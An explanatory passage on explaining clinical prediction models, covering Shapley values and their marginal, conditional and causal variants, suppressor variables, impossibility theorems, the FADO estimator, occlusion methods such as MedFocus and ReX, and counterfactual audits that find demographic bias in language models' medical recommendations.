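Many clinical models use a table of patient characteristics instead of a scan. Their explanations usually rank these characteristics by feature attribution, a score for how much each one contributed to a single prediction. One of the most popular attributions is the Shapley value, which SHAP software computes.

### From a prediction to a ranking

Lloyd Shapley proposed the value in 1953 as a fair way to divide the winnings of a game among players who cooperate. In an explanation, the players are the features and the winnings are the difference between this patient's prediction and the average prediction. Because a feature's contribution can depend on which other features are already known, the Shapley value averages it over all orders in which features can be added:

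φ_i = Σ_{S ⊆ N∖{i}} [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

N is the set of all n features, and S is any subset of N that leaves out feature i. The first bracket is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before i. The term v(S) is the average prediction when only the features in S are known, so the second bracket is the change in that average when feature i is also known.

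Suppose a model estimates a patient's risk of death within 30 days from age, blood pressure and lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen. In this invented example, the average predicted risk is 10%, and the model predicts a 40% risk for an 80-year-old with low blood pressure and high lactate.

| Known features | Average predicted risk |
|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| Age | 14% |
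| Blood pressure | 16% |
| Lactate | 20% |
| Age and blood pressure | 20% |
| Age and lactate | 26% |
| Blood pressure and lactate | 34% |
| All three | 40% |

Three features can be added in six orders. Lactate comes first in two of them and adds 10 points each time. In one order it follows only age and adds 12, and in another it follows only blood pressure and adds 18. In the remaining two it comes last and adds 20. Its average contribution is (2 × 10 + 12 + 18 + 2 × 20) / 6 = 15 points. The same calculation gives blood pressure 10 points and age 5, so the explanation lists lactate first. The three values add up to 30 points, the whole gap between this patient's prediction and the average prediction.

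Researchers commonly rank features for a model as a whole by averaging the size of each feature's Shapley values over many patients. This average leaves out the sign of the values, so readers cannot tell from a high rank whether a feature tends to raise or lower the predicted risk.

### Filling in the unknown features

A trained model usually cannot make a prediction when a patient's record has missing values, so SHAP fills in the features it treats as unknown with values from other patients and averages the resulting predictions. The meaning of the ranking depends on which patients the values come from.

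The conditional version uses patients who share the known values:

v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]

Here f is the model, X_S stands for the features in S, and x_S for this patient's values of them. The marginal version combines the known values with values from the whole population:

v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]

If the only thing known about a patient is that they are 80, the conditional version fills in blood pressures typical of 80-year-olds, while the marginal version uses blood pressures from patients of all ages. Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the two versions agree only when the features are independent of each other. Patient characteristics are rarely independent, so the two versions usually differ.

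Janzing and colleagues give a small example in which the difference is stark. Take two lab tests that are each abnormal (1) in half of all patients and always agree. The model reads only the first test and returns its value. For a patient with two abnormal results, the average predictions are:

| Known tests | Conditional | Marginal |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| First only | 1 | 1 |
| Second only | 1 | 1/2 |
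| Both | 1 | 1 |

Two features can be added in two orders, each with weight ½. The conditional version gives each test ½(1 − ½) + ½(1 − 1) = ¼. The marginal version gives the first test ½(1 − ½) + ½(1 − ½) = ½ and the second test ½(½ − ½) + ½(1 − 1) = 0.

The conditional version credits the second test because anyone who learns its result also learns the first. The marginal version gives it nothing, since changing the second entry never changes the model's output. Janzing and colleagues argue that an explanation of the model should use the marginal version, because it equals the result of an intervention on the model's inputs:

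E[output | do(X_S = x_S)] = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]

The equation holds because changing one entry in the record leaves the others as they were.

Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee, who introduced SHAP in 2017, proposed the conditional version and approximated it with the marginal version, which was easier to compute. Janzing and colleagues argue that the marginal version was the correct one, and that attempts to improve the approximation made the explanations worse. Many papers now call marginal values "interventional", which refers to an intervention on the model's input, not on the patient.

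### The case for conditional values

The marginal version can run the model on combinations of values that no real patient could have. In the example, it combines one normal and one abnormal test result, a pair that never occurs. This is harmless there because the model ignores the second test. But if a model for children is run on a toddler's age and a teenager's weight, its prediction is arbitrary because it was not trained on any such child, and that prediction is still included in the average.

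According to Heskes, Claassen and colleagues in *Causal Shapley Values* (2020), Kjersti Aas, Martin Jullum and Anders Løland argued in 2019 that marginal Shapley values can mislead when features are highly correlated. Aas and her colleagues developed ways to estimate conditional values instead, for example by assuming that the features follow a joint normal distribution.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the right version depends on the purpose. They first took the position of someone refused a loan, who wants to know what would change the bank's decision. They trained a logistic regression to predict default, ranked each applicant's features, and reset up to ten of them to the average, starting from the top of the ranking. The predicted risk of default fell much further with the marginal ranking. This result is close to guaranteed.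 In a linear model with weight β_i and population mean μ_i, the marginal value is

φ_i = β_i (x_i − μ_i)

which is exactly how much the output changes when feature i is reset to its mean.

The formula can also give a Shapley value of zero to a feature that the model uses, and readers often mistake this for a sign that the model ignored the feature. If a model multiplies blood pressure by −0.03, and the mean is 120, a patient at 90 gets a Shapley value of +0.9 and a patient at 120 gets zero. The model uses blood pressure in the same way for both patients, and the second gets zero only because their blood pressure equals the mean.

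Chen and colleagues illustrated the opposing case with drug research. They took real measurements of gene activity from patients with acute myeloid leukaemia, picked 40 of 1,000 genes at random, and simulated a drug response as the sum of those 40 genes' activity plus noise. They then fitted a lasso, a regression that keeps only a few features. Conditional values recovered more of the 40 genes than marginal values at each position in the ranking. A lasso tends to keep one gene from a correlated group, sometimes the wrong one, and conditional values spread credit to the genes it dropped. But the elastic net, another regression, already spreads weight across correlated genes, and with that model marginal values did about as well in a fraction of the computing time.

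Causes were unusually easy to infer from associations in the simulation, because no unmeasured factor affected both the genes and the response, and the response could not affect the genes. Every associated gene was therefore either a cause or correlated with one. Researchers cannot assume that these conditions hold in hospital records. Conditional values are "true to the data" in the sense that they reflect its associations, so in the kidney simulation by Carriero and colleagues they would also assign importance to insulin, the stand-in for diabetes, because it is associated with kidney disease.

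Conditional values can credit a feature that the model never receives. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model on 25,535 participants in an American health survey to predict death within five years from age, income, systolic blood pressure and waist circumference. When they added body mass index to the list of features to explain, it received credit because it is correlated with the others. An auditor could use this to check whether a model that excludes a sensitive characteristic, such as ethnicity, depends on proxies for it, although Chen and colleagues note that a plain correlation analysis can serve the same purpose.

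### Suppressor variables

Both versions can also assign importance to a feature that has no association with the disease. Such a feature, called a suppressor variable, improves a prediction by cancelling noise in another feature. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) describes a minimal example.

Let z be 1 for patients with a disease and −1 for patients without it, with both groups equally common. A blood test measures z, but the machine drifts from day to day by an amount η that averages zero. A control sample measures the drift alone. The two features are

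x₁ = z + η, x₂ = η

and a model that computes x₁ − x₂ recovers z perfectly. On a day when the drift is 2, a patient with the disease has readings of 3 and 2. By the linear formula, the marginal Shapley values are +3 for the blood test and −2 for the control sample. The control sample gets a score twice the size of the model's entire output, although nobody could use it to tell who is ill. Conditional values shrink the problem without removing it. If the drift is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2, they are about 0.82 and 0.18.

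*Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) gives a clinical example. Suppose a disease depends on blood pressure but not on age, and normal blood pressure rises with age. A good model then needs age to judge whether a patient's blood pressure is high for them, so age appears among the important features even though the disease is equally common in old and young people. Considering only the top-ranked features does not solve this problem, because Wilming and colleagues show that a suppressor, the role age plays here, can have more than twice the weight of the informative feature.

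Haufe and colleagues propose a minimum requirement that a method should call a feature important only if the feature is associated with the outcome. They list both versions of SHAP, integrated gradients and counterfactual explanations among the methods that fail it. They conclude that a doctor cannot dismiss a model just because its ranking includes a feature that seems irrelevant, and that a researcher cannot infer from a high rank that a feature is a risk factor or a target for treatment. A simpler model does not solve the problem, since the best linear model in the example also puts a large weight on the control sample.

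The argument concerns what people infer from the scores more than how the scores are calculated. A score of −2 correctly describes the model, whose output falls if someone types a higher number into the control field. If the machine drifts further, both readings rise together and the output stays the same. Neither typing a higher number nor further drift affects whether the patient is ill.

Some methods give the control sample a score of zero. One, called Pattern, scores each feature by its covariance with the model's output, a measure of how much the two vary together. Pattern would still credit insulin in the kidney simulation, because insulin is associated with the model's output. Wilming and colleagues also acknowledge that real suppressors are seldom completely unrelated to the outcome, and when they are related, the correct score is unclear.

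### The impossibility theorems

Marginal values describe the model, but they can mislead a reader who wants to know how the model would respond to a change in one patient's record. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves this for every attribution method that is complete and linear, as SHAP and integrated gradients are. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction. It is linear if, when a model adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the score it would get alone.

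The theorem treats the reader as someone running a diagnostic test on the model. The reader sees the scores and has to decide between two ways the model might behave near this patient, for example whether the predicted risk rises or falls as potassium increases. Sensitivity and specificity are the rates at which the reader correctly recognises each behaviour, in the worst case over all the models that might have produced the scores. The result is

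specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

which is no better than ignoring the scores and tossing a coin.

The result that importance scores may not reveal a model's behaviour near a patient rests on two assumptions. First, the feature must vary continuously around the patient's value, and the comparison data must include values outside that neighbourhood. Second, the class of possible models must include functions that behave in any given way near the patient and are piecewise linear elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size satisfy the second assumption, but linear models do not, and for them the scores do reveal the model's behaviour.

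An example with one feature shows why the theorem holds. Two models both predict a 20% risk for a patient with a potassium level of 4.5, and in both the risk rises in the same way between 4 and 5. Outside that range, one model predicts high risks and the other low risks, so their average predictions over the population are 30% and 10%. With a single feature, the Shapley value is the prediction minus the average, so potassium scores −10 points in the first model and +10 in the second. The signs differ because of predictions for people whose potassium levels are very different from the patient's. Similarly, potassium can get equal scores in a model where risk rises around the patient's level and one where it falls.

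Because the worst case may not be typical, Bilodeau and colleagues also trained neural networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They tried to tell from the scores whether increasing a feature would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. On the tabular data, simpler methods such as the plain gradient sometimes did much better. The datasets covered subjects such as wine, chess and credit. None came from patients, so the experiments do not provide an error rate for clinical models.

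These results are compatible with the success of marginal values in the loan experiment. Chen and colleagues asked what happens when a feature moves all the way to the average, which is what a marginal value measures in a linear model. Bilodeau and colleagues asked about a small change from the patient's current value.

Their remedy is to define the question precisely and run the model repeatedly on altered inputs until the answer is clear. Suppose the question is whether the output changes by more than ε when one feature moves by up to δ, and the output can never change by more than L times the change in the feature. A test that runs the model at n randomly chosen values never raises a false alarm, and it detects a real dependence with probability

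1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, a threshold of 1% and a feature change of 5%, five runs are enough for a probability of 92%. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that can change together. For ten features, such as ten pixels of a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs give a detection rate above 90%.

### Causal Shapley values

Marginal values have another limitation for medical readers, which is that they ignore indirect effects. If smoking damages the lungs and a model reads only a lung function test, smoking gets a score of zero. Heskes and colleagues wanted explanations that take account of how features affect each other in the real world, so they replaced the average prediction with its value under an intervention on the features themselves:

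v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)]

The formula resembles the one Janzing and colleagues defend, but in this version an intervention on one feature can change the others. Each score then splits into a direct effect, from putting the patient's value into the model, and an indirect effect, from the changes the intervention would cause in the features that are still unknown.

One of their examples concerns a model that predicts hours of sleep from obesity and sleep apnoea, a disorder in which breathing repeatedly stops during sleep. The model happens to use only apnoea. Suppose that each unit of apnoea above average lowers the prediction by 60 minutes, and that people one unit above average in obesity are typically half a unit above average in apnoea. For a patient one unit above average in both, the scores in minutes are:

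| Method | Assumed source of the link | Obesity | Apnoea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | Any | 0 | −60 |
| Conditional | Any | −15 | −45 |
| Causal | A genetic predisposition to both | 0 | −60 |
| Causal | Each condition worsens the other | −15 | −45 |

Only the causal scores depend on the medical explanation for the link between obesity and apnoea. Obesity has the same conditional value whether it contributes to apnoea or only shares a cause with it.

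The method of Heskes and colleagues doesn't need a complete causal graph, but it requires the user to sort the features into groups in causal order, for example age and sex, then smoking and diet, then blood pressure and cholesterol. For each group, the user also states whether the remaining links between its features come from a hidden common cause or from mutual influence. The method assumes that no hidden cause links features in different groups. A hidden tendency to take risks that affected both smoking and blood pressure would break that assumption. The published implementation also assumes that the features follow a joint normal distribution, which poorly describes yes-or-no features such as a diabetes diagnosis.

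Even with the right graph, causal Shapley values explain a prediction and not a disease, because the formula still contains the model f. In the kidney simulation, they would move some credit from hypertension to its cause, smoking. They would still credit insulin, because giving insulin changes the "insulin" entry and the model responds to that entry. The graph only describes how the features affect each other, so it does not include the fact that insulin has no effect on the kidneys.

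### FADO and its simulated training data

A more radical approach drops the prediction model and estimates the effects on the outcome directly. Flaxman, Carr and colleagues (2026), in *FADO*, present a neural network that reads a table of observational data and returns an estimated effect for every feature at once. The name stands for Feature-wise Amortized Do-Operators, and the quantity it estimates is

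τ_i = (E[Y | do(X_i = +1)] − E[Y | do(X_i = −1)]) / σ_Y

The values +1 and −1 are one standard deviation above and below the feature's mean, and σ_Y is the standard deviation of the outcome Y. A score of 0.5 means that raising the feature from −1 to +1 would raise the outcome by half a standard deviation.

Flaxman and colleagues trained the network on simulated tables because no collection of real tables includes the true effect of every column. At each of 150,000 training steps, a program drew structural causal models at random, generated a table from each and calculated the true effects from the model's equations. The network learned to predict these effects from the table alone. The main version of the network handles 3 to 15 features, and a wider version handles up to 64.

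On new simulated tables with five features, the estimates correlated with the true effects as follows.

| Simulated data | Plain correlation with the outcome | SHAP | FADO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, normal noise | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.79 |
| Linear, other noise | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.98 |
| Polynomial | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| Random neural network | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.98 |
| Hidden confounder | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.83 |
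| Mixed feature types | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.93 |

SHAP did no better than a plain correlation, which is unsurprising because it was designed to explain predictions. In a separate comparison, Flaxman and colleagues computed the causal Shapley values of Heskes and colleagues using the true causal model, but the values still correlated with the true effects at only 0.52 to 0.77. A variant called do-Shapley, which divides up effects on the outcome instead of effects on a prediction, reached 0.94 to 0.98 using the same causal model. FADO did not use the true causal model, although its test tables came from the same kinds of simulation as its training tables.

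FADO's inferences about patients depend on what those simulations assume. In all 11 families of simulations, the causes form a graph without loops and noise is added to the result. In a linear system, the data can reveal which variable is the cause if the noise is not normally distributed, but with normal noise, "X causes Y" and "Y causes X" can generate identical data. In that case, FADO returns an average over the causal models that fit the table, weighted by how often the simulator produced them. The accuracy of the result therefore depends on how closely the simulator's proportions match the hospital's.

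Two of the families include hidden confounders. By their weights, these families make up about a sixth of the training data, and each of their tables has a single hidden variable that affects three others. Observational medical records probably contain more hidden confounders. None of the families includes feedback, such as doctors adjusting a dose in response to a test result, or tables that contain only selected patients. Such selection reversed the apparent effect of age in the kidney simulation.

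Flaxman and colleagues ran a harder test on real patient characteristics from a causal inference benchmark. They simulated the outcomes so that they knew the true effects, and added decoy features that had no effect. The table gives the range of average effects that each method wrongly assigned to the decoys.

| Decoy | FADO | Ordinary regression |
|---|---|---|
| Pure noise | 0.004–0.008 | 0.002–0.005 |
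| Stand-in for a true cause | 0.18–0.53 | 0.01–0.02 |
| Noisy copy of the outcome | 0.35–1.12 | 1.04–1.86 |
| Noisy copy of a hidden confounder | 0.34–0.81 | 0.06–0.37 |

According to the paper's discussion of limitations, FADO reliably assigns zero to stand-ins, but these figures contradict that. The last row matters most for medicine because it describes the insulin problem, in which a recorded feature reflects an unrecorded disease. FADO made larger errors there than ordinary regression did. It did better than regression on copies of the outcome, which in a hospital might be a procedure that staff record only after the diagnosis.

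FADO missed the real cause in a marketing experiment with 42,613 customers. A company had randomly chosen who received an email, and the email raised website visits by 0.22 standard deviations. FADO estimated this effect at −0.01, but gave 0.16 and 1.03 to two decoys, a stand-in for the email and a noisy copy of the outcome. It did better on 124 real randomised trials without decoys, where its estimates correlated with the trial results at 0.85. But randomisation removes confounding, so simply comparing the two groups already gives the answer in such data. FADO can suggest which features deserve a proper causal study, but its estimates for ordinary hospital records need independent support before anyone acts on them.

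### Causal claims in clinical uses of SHAP

Medical researchers have used Shapley values to draw conclusions about effects. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a 2021 *Nature* paper by Ruishan Liu and colleagues on eligibility criteria for cancer drug trials. Liu and colleagues wanted to know which criteria could be removed without changing the hazard ratio, which compares the death rates of two groups. They wrote that Shapley values near zero "correspond to eligibility criteria that had no effect on the hazard ratio".

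That inference can fail. Suppose adding one criterion raises the hazard ratio by 0.1 when it is applied alone but lowers it by 0.1 when a second criterion is already applied. The first criterion's Shapley value is ½(0.1) + ½(−0.1) = 0, although dropping it would change the hazard ratio with or without the second. The impossibility theorem assumes continuous features, so it does not strictly cover criteria, which are either applied or not. Removing the criterion and recalculating the hazard ratio, as Bilodeau and colleagues recommend, is still safer.

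According to Haufe and colleagues, researchers in intensive care have used explanations of mortality models to look for possible targets for intervention, such as medications. This assumes that whatever changes the prediction also changes the patient's risk of death. The assumption fails for symptoms. A symptom can be an excellent predictor because the disease causes it, but treating the symptom does not change the disease.

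A feature can affect a model's prediction very differently from how it affects a patient's health. In the survey model of Chen and colleagues, higher systolic blood pressure lowered the predicted risk of death within five years. The marginal Shapley values correctly reflect this effect on the prediction, but no doctor would conclude that patients should raise their blood pressure. Serious illness can lower blood pressure, which may explain the pattern, though Chen and colleagues did not investigate this. Doctors are more likely to mistake correlation for causation when a feature is less familiar and they have no prior knowledge to check the ranking against.

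Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for papers that report attributions, on the principle that a ranking is meaningful only together with its assumptions. For a clinical paper, the most useful items would be how the software filled in unknown features and which patients formed the comparison group. Unless the paper explains how the software filled in unknown features, a reader cannot tell whether a listed feature affects the model's output or is merely correlated with one that does.

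The Shapley value supports the statement that high lactate added 15 points to the invented 80-year-old's predicted risk, compared with the average patient, but not the causal claim that high lactate raised her risk of dying by 15 points.

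## Changing part of the input and measuring the effect

Direct experiments on a model range from covering a patch of a scan to altering the numbers inside the network. In occlusion, the simplest version for images, the investigator covers one patch at a time with a plain colour and records how much the output changes. If the predicted probability of pneumonia falls from 0.90 to 0.60 when a patch over the right lung is covered, that patch has an effect of 0.30.

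An investigator can hide a particular region of an image and compare the effect with that of hiding a random region of the same size. Sadanandan and Behzadan did this with CheXagent, the chest X-ray model whose attention they could not inspect. On the VinDr-CXR collection, hiding the area a radiologist had boxed reduced the model's margin by 0.57 more than hiding a random region. On PadChest the difference was 0.04, which chance could explain. Testing only on VinDr-CXR would have suggested that CheXagent generally relies on the part of the image that radiologists mark.

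### MedFocus and named anatomy

Square patches have no anatomical meaning, and a small one may hide too little of a diffuse disease to affect the model's answer. Xiong and colleagues' method, MedFocus, hides whole anatomical regions instead. It uses 11: the heart's outline, the mediastinum (the space between the lungs), the upper mediastinum, and the left and right lungs, collarbones, hila (where vessels and airways enter the lungs) and costophrenic angles (the lungs' lower outer corners).

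MedFocus first finds these regions on the patient's X-ray. It starts with a normal X-ray on which they are already marked, and computes how to move the brightness of that image onto the patient's with as little overall movement as possible. This maps the pixels of the marked heart roughly onto the patient's heart. The technique, called unbalanced optimal transport, allows the total brightness of the two images to differ, which matters because disease can add or remove bright tissue. A medical segmentation model called MedSAM then refines each outline.

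Next, MedFocus blackens a box around each region and measures how much less probable the model's original output becomes:

Δ_c = Σ_t max(0, log p(y_t | x, q, y_<t) − log p(y_t | x̃_c, q, y_<t))

Here x is the original image, x̃_c is the image with region c blackened, and q is the question. The output tokens are y_1, y_2 and so on, and y_<t stands for the tokens before y_t. If the one-word answer "yes" has probability 0.9 with the whole image and 0.3 with the heart blackened, the heart's score is log(0.9/0.3), or about 1.1. MedFocus reports the region with the highest score. It returns the whole image if blackening a region never lowers the output's probability by more than a quarter.

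The table gives the overlap with the radiologists' boxes, in per cent, for direct answers in MedGround-Bench.

| Collection | MedFocus | Best of the 11 other methods |
|---|---|---|
| ImaGenome | 54.3 | 39.2 (gradient-weighted attention) |
| PadChest-GR | 33.0 | 22.7 (gradient-weighted attention) |
| VinDr-CXR | 14.9 | 13.6 (occlusion) |

MedFocus's large lead on ImaGenome is the least informative of the three because the correct answers in ImaGenome resemble the boxes MedFocus can return. MedFocus takes its 11 regions and its normal X-rays from ImaGenome, which also attaches its findings to anatomical regions.

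On VinDr-CXR, where the boxes are much smaller, the lead shrinks to 1.2 points. Only 16% of the area MedFocus returned lay inside the radiologist's box, compared with 22% for ordinary occlusion. MedFocus cannot locate a small nodule if the most specific region it can return is the left lung. The ten-point lead on PadChest-GR is better evidence for the method, since neither the regions nor the normal X-rays came from that collection.

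A large region may also produce a large drop in the answer's probability because it hides more of the image. The lungs are large, and on ImaGenome the reported area included the left lung in 75% of cases and the right lung in 74%. Xiong and colleagues compared each selected region with a box of the same size elsewhere. The average probability of the original answer was 0.22 when they blackened the selected region and 0.57 when they blackened the other box. This shows that location matters, but it doesn't show that MedFocus ranks small regions fairly against large ones.

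The formula creates a further problem when the model writes out its reasoning. MedFocus adds up the drops over all tokens and ignores the rises, so small fluctuations accumulate instead of cancelling out. In a 100-token answer, an average drop of 0.003 per token passes the threshold for naming a region. Xiong and colleagues found that MedFocus returned the whole image less often for step-by-step answers. They suggest that written reasoning makes models use the anatomy more consistently, but the greater length of these answers could alone produce the same result.

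### ReX and the smallest part that suffices

Occlusion asks what happens when a region disappears. ReX, a tool described in *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (2024), also asks which part of the image would be enough on its own. Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, apply it to brain scans and skin lesions. ReX works as follows:

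1. Divide the image at random into four parts.
2. Cover different combinations of parts with a fixed value, usually black, and run the model on each altered image.
3. Give each part a score for its responsibility, based on the combinations that still get the original classification.
4. Divide the parts with high scores into smaller ones and repeat the test.
5. Start again from other random divisions, and combine the scores into a ranking of pixels.
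6. Add pixels to a blank image in the order of the ranking until the model gives the original classification.

*You Only Explain Once* (2023) gives examples of responsibility scores. A part that is sufficient by itself scores 1. If the smallest sufficient combination has five parts, each scores 1/5. A part with no influence scores 0, and ReX stops examining it.

The pixels left at the end form a minimal sufficient pixel set, which Kelly and colleagues call a sufficient explanation. Write keep(S) for the image in which only the pixels in S keep their original values, and hide(S) for the image in which only those pixels are covered. A set S is a sufficient explanation of the classification f(x) if

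f(keep(S)) = f(x)

and no smaller set within S also satisfies the equation. A complete explanation must also be necessary, so that hiding it changes the classification:

f(keep(S)) = f(x) and f(hide(S)) ≠ f(x)

Again, no smaller set within S may satisfy both conditions. Complete explanations are generally larger.

ReX finds only approximately minimal sets, because an exact search would take too long. *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* (2025) also warns that the model's confidence can be very low on a sufficient set, because the definition requires only that the classification stay the same. If a model assigns "tumour" a probability of 98% on the full scan, a fragment that gets "tumour" with 51% is sufficient, although most of the evidence behind the model's confidence lies elsewhere in the scan.

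Sufficient explanations also reveal little about a healthy result. If the model classifies a completely black image as "no tumour", the empty set of pixels is sufficient for that result, so the doctor has nothing to look at. Kelly and colleagues therefore use ReX's results to build counterfactual images for such cases.

### Regions that overlap or interact

Hiding one region at a time can be misleading when two regions carry the same evidence. Suppose a patient has fluid around both lungs, and two hypothetical models are used to detect it. One outputs "fluid" if fluid is visible on either side, while the other outputs "fluid on both sides" only if it is visible on both.

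| | Either side is enough | Both sides are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Hide the left side | No change | Answer changes |
| Hide the right side | No change | Answer changes |
| Hide both sides | Answer changes | Answer changes |
| Sufficient explanations | Left side alone, or right side alone | Both sides together |
| Complete explanation | Both sides together | Both sides together |

For the first model, occlusion gives both sides a score of zero, even though the answer depends entirely on them. For the second, it gives each side the full effect of hiding both, so the scores add up to twice that effect. The two models have the same complete explanation, and only the sufficient explanations show how they differ. A reader who sees just one sufficient explanation for the first model could still conclude that the other side has no influence.

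MedFocus partly deals with redundancy by also hiding four pairs of regions: both lungs, both collarbones, both hila and both costophrenic angles. But 11 regions form 55 pairs, and the test would not detect that a model can use either the heart or the left lung, because it never hides those two together.

A classifier is monotonic if uncovering more of the original image never takes the original classification away. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (2025) proves that, in a monotonic classifier, every set of pixels sufficient for the classification shares at least one pixel with every set necessary for it. Neural networks are not guaranteed to be monotonic. Without that property, one region can be enough to produce the diagnosis alone, while hiding an entirely separate region removes it.

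### What to put in place of the hidden region

Every experiment of this kind replaces the hidden pixels with something else, called the baseline. The measured effect is the difference between the original content and the baseline, so a different baseline can give a different result. *3D ReX* (2025), which extends ReX to three-dimensional brain scans, acknowledges that researchers disagree about what counts as a meaningful occlusion. It cites earlier work in which a black baseline on slices of brain tumours gave explanations that closely matched outlines drawn by people. Black is a relatively natural choice for these images because the area around the head is already black.

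In other medical images, black itself carries information. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (Geiger, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of manometry, a recording of pressure along the gullet. Low values can mean that the normal wave of muscle contractions is absent, which is the disease. Replacing a patch with zeros then barely changes a diseased area and makes a healthy one look diseased. Blurring can also leave a diseased area almost unchanged, because uniformly low values stay low. Blank, blurred and noisy images are also unlike any real recording, and the model never trained on them, so its response to them may not reflect how it handles real ones.

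Geiger and colleagues propose stricter requirements for the baseline. It should contain nothing the model uses as evidence of the disease, look like a plausible medical image, and stay close to the patient's own image. A healthy version of the same scan would meet all three requirements, and they generate one with either of two kinds of image generator. In their tests on three medical datasets, integrated gradients produced more faithful heatmaps with these baselines than with black, blurred or noisy ones.

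Part of this advantage is automatic, because integrated gradients gives a score of zero to any pixel that matches the baseline. This produces a clean heatmap when only the diseased area differs. But if the healthy version retains a scanner mark, the mark also scores zero, even in a model that relies on it. A developer should therefore check that the model classifies the healthy version as healthy, because the first condition fails if the mark alone still produces the diagnosis.

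Evidence from MedFocus complicates the case for realistic replacements. When Xiong and colleagues replaced each region with healthy-looking tissue from the RadEdit image editor, the average overlap with the radiologists' boxes was 32.3%, compared with 37.9% for plain black boxes. This is surprising because they had used RadEdit to select the benchmark's cases. However, the gap narrowed to 32.7% versus 33.8% when they changed only the pixels inside each region's outline instead of its whole box. A black box also destroys the context around a region, which strengthens the signal. The scores measure whether the reported region matches the radiologists' box, so they don't establish that the model responds to black boxes as it does to real anatomy.

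Jiang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Causal Reasoning Method for Explaining Medical Image Segmentation Models*, take replacement patches from real images. They study segmentation models, which outline a structure pixel by pixel instead of naming a disease. They choose a small region of interest, swap a patch near it for a random crop from another image in the dataset, and measure how the outline in the region changes. Repeating this with N crops, b_1 to b_N, gives an average treatment effect for patch p:

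ATE_p = (1/N) Σ_t [M(f(X | do(X_p = b_t))) − M(f(X))]

X is the image, f(X) is the model's outline, and M is the Dice score, which measures how well two outlines overlap. Jiang and colleagues first try three swaps per patch and discard patches that have almost no effect, then use 50 crops for each remaining patch. They colour a patch red if the swaps make the outline worse on average, because its original content was helping, and blue if the outline improves.

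"Treatment effect" normally refers to patients, but in this formula the treatment is a swapped patch and the average is over replacements within one image. Choosing every patch at random avoids confounding, but the result does not show how a medical treatment works. The average can also hide interactions. If half of the crops improve the outline by 0.1 and half worsen it by 0.1, the patch scores zero despite its influence. Even with real crops, the altered image can look unrealistic, since a square of one patient's skin in the middle of another's can leave visible edges or introduce a second lesion.

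### Changing who the patient is said to be

Some interventions are easier with text, because an investigator can change one word in a case and the sentence will still read naturally. In a study published in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025, Mahmud Omar and colleagues gave nine large language models 1,000 emergency department cases, each in 32 versions that differed only in details such as the patient's race, income, housing or gender identity. According to AIM Research's *Not All Patients Are Equal in the Eyes of AI*, half of the cases were real and half were synthetic. The models produced more than 1.7 million outputs, about six per model for each version of a case.

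*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* summarises the results. The models more often directed patients labelled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+ towards urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments. They recommended mental health assessments for some LGBTQIA+ groups about six to seven times as often as for other groups. They recommended advanced imaging more often for patients with high incomes. The patterns appeared in all nine models, and neither clinical reasoning nor guidelines justified them.

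Because the clinical facts stayed constant, the labels caused these differences in the recommendations. Hospital records alone could not show this, since patients' income is associated with their illnesses and their access to care. The experiment measures the effect of writing "low income" in a case, which differs from the effect of being poor. A changed answer is not always an error, since age and sex are relevant to many diagnoses. Omar and colleagues' conclusion of bias therefore depends on the medical judgement that the labels should not have mattered.

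In *Beyond Accuracy*, Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026) ran a smaller audit of six models on 150 questions from an American medical licensing exam. They placed one of six descriptions, such as "Black female", before each question and compared each model's answer with its answer to the original question. The answers differed in 1,097 of 5,400 comparisons, or 20.3%.

This figure probably overstates the effect of race and sex. The software gave patients an age of 45 unless it recognised an age at the start of the question, so one case about a 25-year-old woman began by describing a 45-year-old white man. The tested medical models also ran with a setting that makes their answers partly random, and Purkayastha and colleagues don't subtract the changes that would occur if the same model answered the same question twice. Their rates for individual models range from 16.0% for MedGemma 27B to 59.3%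 for OpenBioLLM 8B and average 36%, so they must measure something different from the overall rate of 20.3%.

The audit also tested "counterfactual fragility". Each model had to make the smallest realistic change to a case that would make a specified different answer correct, then answer the changed case. In one successful attempt, MedGemma raised a patient's weight from 50 to 100 kg, which raised the correct heparin dose from 1,500 to 3,000 units. Only 228 of 900 attempts (25.3%) succeeded.

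Accuracy was a poor guide to success on this task. A version of Qwen 32B trained on the outputs of DeepSeek R1 answered 81.6% of the original questions correctly but made a valid change in only 10.0% of attempts. MedGemma 27B did best, answering 87.1% correctly and making a valid change in 63.3% of attempts. In 57% of the failures, the model made a plausible change that left the answer the same, and in 26% it changed too much.

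The low success rate reflects the test's design as well as the models' causal understanding. The software always chose the first alternative answer as the target, and some alternatives may be impossible to reach with a small change. Other language models judged whether the changes were plausible, and no doctors checked their judgements. GPT-4o mini, one of the models under test, made 837 of the 900 judgements.

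### Whether written reasoning drives the answer

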